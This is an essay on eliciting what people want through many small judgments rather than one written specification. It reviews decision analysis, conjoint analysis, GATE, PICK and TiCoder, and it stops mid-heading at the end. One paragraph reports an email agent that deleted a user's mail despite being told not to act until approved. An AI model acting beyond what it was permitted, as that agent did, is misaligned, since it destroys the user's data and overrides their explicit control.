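# Eliciting what a person wants through many small judgments instead of one specification

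## The idea and the argument for it

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions and drawing inferences from the answers. It is an alternative to the usual way of handing over a task, where the person writes one description in advance and a colleague or program acts on it. Decision analysts and market researchers have used elicitation for decades. AI researchers now use it too, because software increasingly acts on short written requests, which leave things out.

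*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and yields 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and yields 1, 3, 4. Both fit the request, and a program that writes code from it may choose either without saying so. The person could write a more detailed request, but only if they notice the ambiguity. Alternatively, a program could find the ambiguity and ask whether 2 belongs in the result, and a one-word answer would show which reading the person meant.

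Suppose someone wants a regular expression (a pattern that a computer matches against text) for the countries of North America. They may or may not want to include the Caribbean. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues point out that such questions have no canonical answer, so even a perfect language model would need a human to decide. A good model will often guess right where most people want the same thing, which probably covers a large share of everyday requests, and elicitation is for the rest.

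### The terms

A person's intent is what they want done, including in cases they have not yet thought about. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, separating intents, such as recommending a restaurant, from the details needed to carry them out, such as the city and the budget. The wider sense is more useful for comparing methods, because a method that recommends a good restaurant in the wrong city has also failed.

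A specification is one statement, written in advance, of what the person wants. A small judgment is an answer to one narrow question, such as a yes or no, a preference for A over B, or a pick from a short list. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses picks from a short list to tell programs apart. A candidate is a possible version of the intent that the answers so far have not ruled out. In the duplicates example, the answer reduces two candidates to one.

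Elicitation is the whole process of asking questions, getting answers and inferring preferences from them. The answers are of little use unless they help with cases nobody asked about. A preference model is the formula or program that turns answers into predictions about new cases. It can be as simple as a list of conditions or as complex as a neural network. Some methods don't use a preference model. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues, 2008) describes interactive procedures that ask which of two solutions the person prefers and use the reply only to guide the search for the next solution. This works when the person needs one good solution, but much less well when a program must handle thousands of new cases alone.

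### A rule for archiving email

Suppose an assistant may archive any email that has no protected feature. The owner of the inbox may want to protect some, all, or none of four features: the email comes from a known sender, is less than a month old, has an attachment, or is unread. Each feature is either protected or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. They range from archiving everything to keeping any email with at least one of the four features.

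At first, all 16 rules are candidates. The assistant shows the owner an unread message from a stranger, two months old, with no attachment, and asks whether to archive it. Only its being unread could protect this message. If the owner says to keep it, the eight rules that protect unread messages remain, and if the owner says to archive it, the other eight remain. Four questions like this, one for each feature, leave a single rule. A badly chosen question eliminates no rules. For example, all 16 rules archive an old message from a stranger that the owner has already read and that has no attachment, so the answer is already known.

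The example is invented, but an agent did delete real email in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the inbox was so large that the software had to compact its running record of the task, and the instruction was lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports the loss of the entire inbox, while a command in Yue's screenshot targets messages older than 15 February that were not on a keep list. In either case, better questions would not have helped, because Yue had already given the agent a clear instruction. Elicitation can establish what a person wants, but a system that acts on the result still has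 to follow it.

### Five premises

The case for using many small judgments instead of one specification rests on five premises, and evidence for one does not support the others.

1. People judge particular cases better than they describe what they want. This is false if people convey their intent just as accurately, with no more effort, by writing a description.
2. Well-chosen questions each settle a lot. This is false if most answers leave nearly all the candidates standing, however carefully someone picks the questions.
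3. The number of questions needed is bearable. This is false if people tire or give up before the answers have narrowed things down enough to act on.
4. The answers express the wish, and not the wording or the person's tiredness. This is false if people change their answers when only the phrasing or the position of a question changes.
5. The answers combine into the whole the person wanted. This is false if sincere answers, put together, produce decisions that the person would reject.

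There are two reasons to believe that judging cases is easier than describing what one wants. One is that a person may know the rule but lack the notation to write it down. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from a spreadsheet user who knows exactly how a column of names should look but cannot write the regular expression. Examples give that user another way to convey the rule. The other reason is that the person may have no complete rule to write down. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) lists what a good description demands: finding the features that matter, weighing them against each other, and foreseeing how they interact in odd cases. Someone who says they enjoy tennis articles may want tournament news or help with their serve, and may never have had reason to separate the two.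 Answering questions could partly create this person's preference as well as reveal it, which makes elicitation more valuable but also makes it harder to say what a correct result would be.

The claim about describing is easily confused with a related claim that has been influential in AI research. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that this can fail when the whole task is to answer a yes-or-no question, because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation. The same problem arises in the email example, where deciding whether the assistant was right to archive a message takes the owner the same thought as deciding whether to archive it. Small judgments therefore save the owner work only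 when the preference model generalises correctly from a handful of answers to thousands of messages.

The premises about what questions settle and how many a person can answer lead to conflicting requirements. Prasad and colleagues require that the human's part be both "meaningful" and "moderate". People who must approve a long formula tend to accept it without checking it carefully, so the questions have to be concrete. But people who must answer many concrete questions become exhausted and make mistakes, so each question has to separate many candidates. A question that does this and is also easy to answer may not exist.

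*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* argues that a system can usually reach the best decision without knowing all of a person's preferences, because some concern outcomes that cannot occur and others barely affect the choice. If an inbox contains no attachments, for example, an email assistant can skip the question about them. Li and colleagues write the trade-off between alignment and effort as a formula to maximise, α × alignment − β × cost, where alignment is the match between the model's behaviour and what the person wants, cost is the person's effort, and α and β set how much each counts. A method that asks fifty questions can therefore score lower than a paragraph of instructions even when it is more accurate.

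Doubts about whether people's answers express what they want predate language models. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) took it as well established that different questioning techniques produce very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. Asking again can correct a random slip, but not the effect of a wording that pushes every answer in the same direction.

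Combining the answers may be the step where the assistant has the most trouble detecting its own mistakes. Suppose the owner of the inbox wants to keep messages with attachments from known senders and archive everything else. The assistant asks its four questions, each about a message with exactly one feature. None of these messages has both a known sender and an attachment, so the owner truthfully replies "archive" four times. The assistant concludes that it can archive every message, including one from a colleague with a contract attached. This rule is wrong because none of the 16 candidates matched what the owner wanted.

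The tool that Prasad and colleagues built can warn the user when no candidate rule fits the answers. In the email case exactly one candidate fits, so the tool would give no such warning, even though the owner's rule is not on the list. A longer list would include that rule but would require more answers. With four features, each present or absent, there are 16 kinds of message and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into keep and archive. Four yes-or-no answers cannot single out one rule among that many.

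### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of these methods comes from decision analysis, which uses a number, called utility, to measure how much a person values each possible outcome. The standard gamble, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described in 1947, finds that number through choices. The analyst asks the person to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p, and varies p until the person has no preference. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the utility of the certain outcome is that value of p. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) extended the approach to choices in which several goals conflict. Their preface describes the aim as helping a decision maker "clarify in his own mind" which action to choose, so for them the questions served the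 person's own thinking as much as the analyst's records. Wallenius and colleagues rated the book's method as the leading one for choosing among a limited set of options.

Marketing developed its own version, conjoint analysis, in the same years. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) traces the theory to a 1964 paper on measurement by Duncan Luce and John Tukey, and the first article in a marketing journal to Paul Green and Vithala Rao in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled the article as a first attempt to see what the technique could do for marketing research. By then he could count hundreds of applications. In conjoint analysis, people rate, rank or choose between descriptions of products, and the analyst works out how much each property contributed to their judgments. One study of credit cards covered 12 properties, which allowed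 186,624 possible cards. The designers selected 64 of them and showed each respondent eight. In the usual preference model, each level of each property, such as a $20 annual fee, gets a number, and a card's score is the sum of its numbers. In the mid-1980s Richard Johnson introduced software that chose later questions based on earlier answers. The method is still widely used, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents a platform that illustrates the options with AI-generated text and images.

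In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues combined asking about preferences with making the decision. The standard gamble requires a series of questions for every outcome, and their example, a decision about prenatal testing, had more than 70 outcomes, so they did not try to measure them all. Their program starts from preferences typical of the population, asks the question whose answer should most improve the decision, and stops when the expected loss from stopping is small enough.

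Programming by example dates from the 1970s and reached ordinary users through Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature, which infers how to reformat a column from a few filled cells. Machine learning researchers came to use small judgments through work on training agents by reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as a simulated robot's backflip. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer. Earlier systems had learned from human ratings and rankings on simpler tasks.

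In nearly all of this work, a researcher had to decide beforehand which properties the questions could be about. Language models loosened that restriction because they can read each answer and then write a new question in ordinary words. In a 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues named this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and compared it with written prompts and labelled examples. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) cites GATE and still cites the older work of Keeney and Raiffa. By November 2026, Chan and Cotterell were using a language model to propose the candidates themselves, as programs in a general-purpose language, and choosing each question by how much its answer should narrow the candidates.

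## Can people judge cases better than they can describe their wishes?

Someone describing what they want has to think in advance of the relevant features, how much each one matters, and the unusual cases. Judging a single email is easier because the email shows which features are present. The argument for small judgments assumes that judging is much easier than describing. Experiments suggest that people leave out features and fail to foresee cases, but know how much weight they give to features better than many researchers expected.

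### Where descriptions go wrong

Moral psychology offers good evidence that people can apply a rule they cannot state. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave 332 people pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. In one story, a man pulls a lever that drops someone in front of a runaway boxcar, whose body slows the boxcar and saves five people. In the other, the lever diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and someone falls in front of it as a side effect. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they judged harm used as a means more severely than harm that was a side effect.

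The researchers then showed participants pairs that they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. An explanation passed if it named any real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. 81% of explanations passed for pairs that contrasted acting with failing to act, but only 32% passed for pairs that contrasted a means with a side effect. Some people said they must have clicked the wrong button, and some assumed facts that the story ruled out. If participants had written down their moral rules in advance, they would probably have included the difference between acting and failing to act but left out the difference between a means and a side effect.

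People also leave out things they know. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), teachers used text chat to tell a learner which objects were valuable. Many said right away that pink circles were the best, but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Someone explaining how to sort their inbox might likewise write "keep anything from my manager" and never mention that newsletters can be deleted.

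Psychologists distinguish recall, producing something from memory, from recognition, identifying it when it appears. Recognition is usually easier. For example, someone who cannot name the actor in a film may still pick the name from a list. Reilly and Doherty (1992) applied this distinction to decisions in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. They asked people to pick out their own policy, meaning the weight they gave to each piece of information, from a set. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to find their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. They recognised the policy they had stated no better than one that the researchers had calculated from their decisions.

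Judging an email is only partly like recognizing an actor's name in a list. The name was already in memory, but the owner of the inbox may never have decided what to do with a two-year-old invoice. The answer may then be a constructed preference, one the person forms while answering.

Evidence about the weights people give to different attributes is more favourable to descriptions. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, recount the experiments that made psychologists sceptical, especially those of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. Participants in those experiments could not say accurately what had influenced even simple choices, such as which socks to buy. Cash and Oppenheimer tested this with conjoint analysis. People chose 14 times among three imaginary homes that differed in six attributes, then divided 100% among the attributes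 according to how much each had counted. The researchers compared these figures with weights inferred from the choices. In a further study, people who knew their own weights better were more satisfied with their choices.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 between the weights people stated and the weights that best fitted their choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Decision scientists had predicted much less self-knowledge. But in experiments like these, the researchers supply the list of attributes, and people report their weights after making the choices. Someone writing instructions for an assistant has no such list and has not made a set of choices first, so the result is weak evidence that an unaided description will be complete.

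### The GATE experiment

Li and colleagues directly compared descriptions with questions. Their objective trades off alignment against effort, as described earlier. They held effort roughly constant by giving everyone up to five minutes, and measured alignment. Each of the 388 participants used one method in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

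In the GATE conditions, GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, asked one of three types of question:

- **Cases to judge**, such as whether the person would read an article with a given title and summary.
- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- **Open-ended questions**, such as what hobbies the person has and why they find them captivating.

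Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Two more groups, for articles only, labelled real news items as interesting or not. One group saw random items from a collection of 160,000, and the other saw items a program had picked for variety.

Afterwards everyone judged a set of cases that the researchers had kept out of the questioning: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 possible email addresses. GPT-4 read each person's answers or paragraph and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. The score for a case is the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

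Li and colleagues also wanted to reward speed, so they plotted the average gain in this score against time and took the area under the curve. Suppose one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and then nothing, while another rises steadily to 0.10 over five minutes. Both end at the same level, but the area is 0.45 for the first method and 0.25 for the second.

By this measure, open-ended questions beat every non-GATE method for articles. They beat written paragraphs for email addresses but only matched them for the bread question. The paper shows the size of these gains only in bar charts. The 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues reported wins over written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing, especially when they only had to judge cases or say yes or no.

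For email addresses, the written paragraphs left GPT-4 slightly worse at predicting participants' judgments than it had been with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Most people would accept .edu too, so GPT-4 would have done better by ignoring the description. Writers also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before they saw the held-out cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread question, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

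Part of the advantage was speed, which limits how far this supports the premise. When Li and colleagues compared only the scores at the end of the five minutes, questions still tended to score higher, but often by margins too small to rule out chance. The result for email addresses also depended on the model making the predictions. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a later model, open-ended questions still did better for articles but did worse for email addresses.

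They blame careless answers, which misled GPT-4o more than GPT-4. In their example, a participant answered "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, and then accepted user@domain.edu. But the answer may not have been careless. "No" can mean that a period is optional or forbidden, and GPT-4o predicted as if it were forbidden.

A larger difficulty is that the most successful questions were open-ended, so they asked for descriptions rather than small judgments, though the descriptions were shorter and on topics someone else had chosen. The experiment therefore best supports the idea that people describe their wishes better when prompted. For articles and for email addresses, at least one of the two narrower types of question also beat the alternatives. In the preprint, yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three domains, though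 the groups for the bread question were too small to rule out chance. But labelling real articles, the purest form of judging cases in the experiment, did worse than open-ended questions.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023. A current model would probably ask better questions but also infer more of what a person wants from a short paragraph, so the gap could have grown or shrunk. The rerun with GPT-4o doesn't show which, because it reused GPT-4's questions.

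### Training models to ask

GPT-4 asked its questions with no special training. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a small language model to ask better ones. For each task, such as recommending a book, GPT-4 was given a user's profile and wrote a reference answer. The small model then had ten conversations with a simulated user, a second language model playing the person in the profile. Dou and Liu trained the small model towards the conversation that made the reference answer most likely and away from the one that made it least likely.

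GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the final responses of the model trained with TO-GATE to those of the untrained model 83.15% of the time. STaR-GATE, an earlier method that learned only from good conversations, scored 73.83%. GPT-4's choices also depended on which response came first, with TO-GATE winning 89.90% of comparisons in one order and 76.33% in the other. Dou and Liu averaged the two results, but the gap between them was larger than TO-GATE's improvement over STaR-GATE.

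TO-GATE's evaluation involved no real people. A language model played the user, and GPT-4 both defined the right answer and judged the results. Li and colleagues had earlier compared simulated users with their human participants. The simulations ranked the methods much as people did for recommending articles and validating email addresses, but not for the question about stealing bread, where personal values mattered most. TO-GATE is good evidence that training can make questions more relevant to a profile that already exists in writing, but a real person with a half-formed wish has no such profile.

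In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Those who worked with a model trained to help people discover what they wanted were more satisfied with the conversation and the finished text, and they took less time. Some of the margins were narrow. 84% rated their conversation with the trained model at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without the training, which is a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

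### Turning a vague word into a definition

A single word can make a wish hard to describe clearly. A teacher who wants essays with "originality" may mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such descriptions soft, and define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. In their test with 62 people, descriptions that readers rated as softer had also drawn a larger number of distinct interpretations from other readers (correlation 0.73).

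The AttriFy system estimates the softness of a description on a scale from 0 to 100 by having a language model write ten ways to apply it and measuring how much these differ in meaning. If the score is 65 or higher, the system keeps asking questions. Otherwise, it proposes a definition, written as a small program that scores every essay, and the user can accept, reject or refine it.

In the researchers' worked example, a teacher says that an essay should "take a clear stance", which scores 58. The system proposes a program that looks for a thesis-like sentence in the first paragraph, then asks whether the writer must keep the same position throughout. The teacher says yes, so the ambiguous phrase now has two parts that a program can check.

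The user study went less smoothly than the worked example. Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and a plain chatbot that proposed definitions at every step. Holter and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people felt they could express what they meant with each tool. For a similar task, 16 said they would choose the chatbot and 12 AttriFy. Further answers raised the softness score almost as often as they lowered it. One participant began by asking for strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible sources and integration of the findings, and the score rose from 39 to 62. Each answer would have helped another teacher understand the participant better, but it also added something hard to compute.

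People also accepted about nine in ten of the definitions that either tool offered. When the researchers ran the definitions on 200 essays, 38% of the definitions scored more than half the essays zero, and most worked by looking for words from a fixed list. A reasonable-sounding summary of a program is easy to approve. Asking the teacher to compare two essays that the program scores very differently would have been a harder test, and closer to the kind of judgment this premise is about.

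### What written descriptions do better

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people with no programming experience built personal filters for social media posts by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompts produced the best filters. People therefore did better by describing what they wanted than by judging cases, which counts against the premise. The result fits better with GATE, where the best questions also drew out descriptions. Participants had trouble improving their filters with every method, and some began putting examples into their prompts.

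A sentence can cover many cases at once. The inbox owner whose rule the four questions missed could have written "keep attachments from known senders, archive everything else". To establish that rule from judgments alone, without assuming anything about its form, the assistant would need a verdict on all 16 kinds of message. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) similarly found that artificial agents taught better by demonstration on easy tasks and better through language as tasks became harder. Human teachers may differ, but a rule with several conditions would still need many examples.

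Writers can also bring up any subject they like from the start, while people answering questions depend on the questioner to reach it. When Li and colleagues used the open model Mixtral to ask the questions, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns, until the participant asked to talk about running instead. It then asked whether running could build resilience in various situations, including post-apocalyptic scenarios.

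A description can also include a reason. An assistant told to "keep invoices, because the tax office may ask for them" can infer that it should keep receipts too, but it cannot infer that from a yes to one invoice. The owner can also reread a written rule, show it to a colleague, change one clause, or decide the rule is wrong. Cushman and colleagues found that people could often explain why they had judged harm through physical contact more harshly than harm without it, but were reluctant to defend the distinction as morally valid. A system trained on their ratings would still apply the distinction. GATE's scoring cannot detect this problem because it treats a person's judgments of held-out cases as correct and counts any description that disagrees as a mistake.

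### Which wishes suit which method

Judging cases works best for wishes that people recognize on sight but struggle to explain, such as which of two drafts sounds more like them. It also helps with technical matters, such as email addresses, whose relevant features they have never listed. Either way, the cases must vary enough to bring out features the person would not have mentioned.

Writing a specification is better than judging cases when the person already has a rule, particularly one that has exceptions or comes from outside, such as a contract that requires a firm to keep certain emails for seven years. The owner's feelings about individual messages would not reveal that requirement. Open-ended questions are a middle option for someone who has plenty to say about a subject, such as their taste in reading, but does not know which parts matter.

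Many wishes have some parts that are easy to state and others that are easier to judge case by case. The owner of an inbox can write "never archive anything from my lawyer" in a few seconds and should not have to answer a series of questions instead. The same owner may not know what rule separates the newsletters worth keeping from the rest, and would find it easier to look at a dozen of them and decide.

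## Choosing among candidate programs by judging examples

Looking at a dozen newsletters helps an inbox's owner only if the plausible rules would treat some of them differently. The assistant can therefore write several rules first and then look for messages on which their results differ. Programming researchers have taken this method furthest, because a computer can run two programs on the same input and compare the results.

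The method can help even people who know how to read programs. In September 2025, Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a regular expression that recognises valid dates written as dd-mm-yyyy. It returned this:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

The expression looks plausible, but it puts the month first, so it accepts 12-31-2025 and rejects 31-12-2025. When asked to exclude impossible dates too, GPT-5 wrote a much longer expression that lacks a pair of brackets, so it accepts "29" as a date. Both mistakes are easy to overlook in the expressions, but anyone can say whether 31-12-2025 is a valid date.

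### Distinguishing examples

The string 31-12-2025 is a distinguishing example, a concrete case that the remaining candidates treat differently. An expression with the day first accepts it and one with the month first rejects it, so either answer from the person counts against one of them. The string 05-05-2025 would not help because both expressions accept it.

The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used a solver for logical constraints to assemble short programs from a set of components. The solver finds a program that fits all the examples so far, then searches for a second program that also fits them and an input for which the two give different outputs. Lecture slides from Purdue University call these "distinguishing inputs". An oracle, meaning any source of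 correct outputs, provides the output for that input, and the search starts again.

Jha and colleagues used the method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. The malware itself can be the oracle, since running it shows the correct output. People are less reliable oracles, so tools that question them need a way to handle mistakes and doubt.

### How PICK works

Prasad and colleagues built PICK to let people choose between candidates in this way. The user describes what they want in ordinary words, and a language model writes about four candidates. The candidates need to be varied, because if they all contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. To vary them, PICK can use several models, sample one model repeatedly, or make small changes to an expression. Researchers can also write candidates that contain common, documented misunderstandings of a language.

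PICK then computes the differences between the sets of strings that the candidate regular expressions accept. For two candidates, A and B, it looks for strings that only A accepts and strings that only B accepts. If both kinds exist, it shows the user one of each. If B accepts everything that A does and more, PICK shows one string that only B accepts and one that both accept. With more than two candidates, it looks for strings that divide the whole group. It limits each search to about a second, so the user may get a good example instead of the best one.

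The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it "unsure", which changes nothing. PICK scores the two answers differently:

- **Accept:** every candidate that accepts the string gets an upvote, and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote.
- **Reject:** every candidate that accepts the string gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.

Without this difference, a candidate could win just by rejecting many strings. An expression that matched nothing would agree with the user about every string the user rejected. PICK requires a winner to have at least one upvote, so the winner must accept something the user wants.

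PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes. In early trials one was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two reduced the percentage who did so by 27% on average. PICK lowers the threshold back to one when two candidates differ on only one string. For example, `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, so no second example could separate them.

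A session can end with one candidate that has enough upvotes, or with none because the user has eliminated them all. It can also stall if the user's answers contradict each other without confirming or eliminating the remaining candidates.

### A run with file paths

Prasad and colleagues demonstrate PICK on a request for an expression that matches Unix file paths. The language model proposes four candidates, R1 to R4. This table shows each candidate's total upvotes ("up") and downvotes ("down") after each answer.

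| Path shown | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | 1 up | 1 down | 1 down | 1 up |
| `../a/` | accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 2 down (out) | 2 up |
| `/a` | accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 3 down | 3 up |
| `//` | reject | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down | 3 down | 3 up |

R1 and R4 accept `/a/a`, so they get upvotes, while R2 and R3 get downvotes. R2 and R4 accept `../a/`, which gives R3 its second downvote and eliminates it. R2 goes next because it rejects `/a`. Only R1 accepts `//`, so the user's rejection eliminates R1 and has no effect on the other scores. R4 wins with three upvotes and no downvotes. (The paper's prose twice names the wrong expressions in explaining these votes, but its table follows the rules.)

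With a threshold of one downvote, R4 would have won after two answers instead of four. The extra answers protect against mistakes. If the user had rejected `/a/a` by mistake, a one-vote rule would have eliminated R4, the right expression, because R4 accepts that path. Under the two-vote rule, R4 stays in with one downvote. The user can also see and change all earlier answers, which can bring back an eliminated candidate.

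### What the PICK studies found

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on paid online participants with programming experience. For regular expressions, they compared three groups of 50. One group chose from a list of candidates without any examples, and could also say that none was right. The other two used PICK, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The researchers ran the same comparison for access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what, such as which teaching assistants may grade an assignment. The table shows the percentage of each group that got each problem right.

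| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups scored higher than the list-only group on every problem. Their gains on strings, dates and the accounting policy are unlikely to be due to chance. Only one PICK group had a clear advantage on times and on the gradebook policy, and neither did on variable names or the network policy. Hiding the list made no reliable difference.

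The first problem asked for strings with a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who had only the list, 19 chose an expression that accepts only strings of even length. The string "aba" would have exposed the error, since it meets the description but the expression rejects it. Thirteen people in this group said they regularly used regular expressions, but none of them got both the strings and the dates right.

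The result for dates is harder to interpret. None of the four candidates was correct, so the researchers counted participants as right if they eliminated all four. But careless answers also eliminate candidates. In the access-control study, where a correct policy was always available, each PICK group was two to four times as likely as the list-only group to eliminate everything. Some of the success with dates may therefore come from a general tendency to eliminate every candidate. The gains on strings and the accounting policy are better evidence, because eliminating everything counted as a mistake there.

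The third study used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". Fifty people who were not assumed to know the notation used PICK to solve three problems. Prasad and colleagues compared them with people trained in the notation who had written formulas for the same problems in two earlier studies. The PICK users were right 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the two earlier studies.

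Most of that lead came from one problem. The tasks also differed, since the novices judged examples to choose from a set of formulas that included a correct one, while the trained participants had to write a formula themselves. The study shows that judging examples lets beginners use a notation they cannot read, but not that PICK is better than training. PICK users who reached the right formula made a median of 8 to 16 judgments, depending on the problem, with three to nine candidates. The number was higher because a formula needed four upvotes to win in these studies.

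### TiCoder: judging tests for ordinary code

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to general programming languages such as Python. Its system, TiCoder, uses a language model to write candidate functions and tests. Each test pairs an input with an output. TiCoder runs the tests on all the candidates and gives priority to tests that split them fairly evenly. It then asks the developer whether a test matches what they want. If the developer says yes, TiCoder removes the candidates that fail the test, and if they say no, it removes the candidates that pass.

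The developer can also answer "undefined", which removes no candidate programs. It suits tests that have no right answer, such as one that gives −4 to a square-root function meant only for positive numbers. It also suits tests whose right answer changes, such as one that expects the current day to be Sunday.

Lahiri illustrates the process with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." In the first test, the inputs are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and the expected output is [2, 3], which the developer approves. In the second, the inputs are [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and the expected output is [2, 2]. The developer rejects it because each shared element should appear only once, and TiCoder removes the candidates that keep duplicates. The first test could not identify those candidates because neither of its lists contains a duplicate.

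A "no" doesn't specify the correct output. In this example, the developer wants a single 2, but a faulty function that returned an empty list would also remain a candidate. A second version of TiCoder therefore asks the developer to type the correct output.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested both versions of TiCoder on 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Each person did three tasks, one with each version and one with a plain list of five suggestions. Four of the five were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was correct. Participants could run the code, so the comparison was fairer than one based on reading alone. In the TiCoder conditions, participants first answered questions about two tests, and correct answers removed one or two of the faulty programs.

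Average correctness was 0.40 with the plain list, 0.84 when participants approved or rejected tests, and 0.64 when they typed the output. Only the gain from approving or rejecting tests was large enough to rule out chance. Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder (28 and 30 on a 100-point scale) than with the plain list (45). They took slightly less time on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

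In 2026 Lahiri cited the rise from 40% to 84% and described the participants as 15 professional developers, but according to the original paper, six worked in industry and nine in academia. The study is small, and its programs came from a model that is now several generations old. A current model would make fewer outright mistakes on tasks like these, leaving fewer bad programs for the tests to remove.

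In the studies of both tools, the researchers wrote the description and participants looked for a program that matched it. This made the answers easy to mark, but participants were interpreting someone else's wish. People choosing for themselves would know more about what they want, but might change their minds when they saw an unexpected example.

### Examples that are hard to judge

One TiCoder task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw this test with 0 filled in approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half said 0 and half said 3. Judging the answer was therefore easier than producing it, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the test had shown 3. This matters because a single wrong answer in TiCoder can eliminate every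 correct program.

Database queries are another difficult case because a query's result makes sense only alongside the data. The person may have to check a table of results against several other tables. Prasad and colleagues left them out of PICK partly for this reason, citing an earlier system, APEL, whose users struggled to check totals and other calculations even on small databases.

An example can also separate the candidates well without being very informative to the user. The string 10-10-2012 might distinguish an expression that requires hyphens from one that requires slashes, but the user cannot tell from it which number is the day. The string 22-04-2012 shows that the day comes first. PICK therefore also asks the language model to suggest examples, which are more likely to make sense to people.

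A long program can still be judged through short examples. A policy may run to hundreds of lines, but each example is a single request by one person to do one thing to one resource. Similarly, a long expression for dates can be tested with a short date.

### When a computer cannot find the differences

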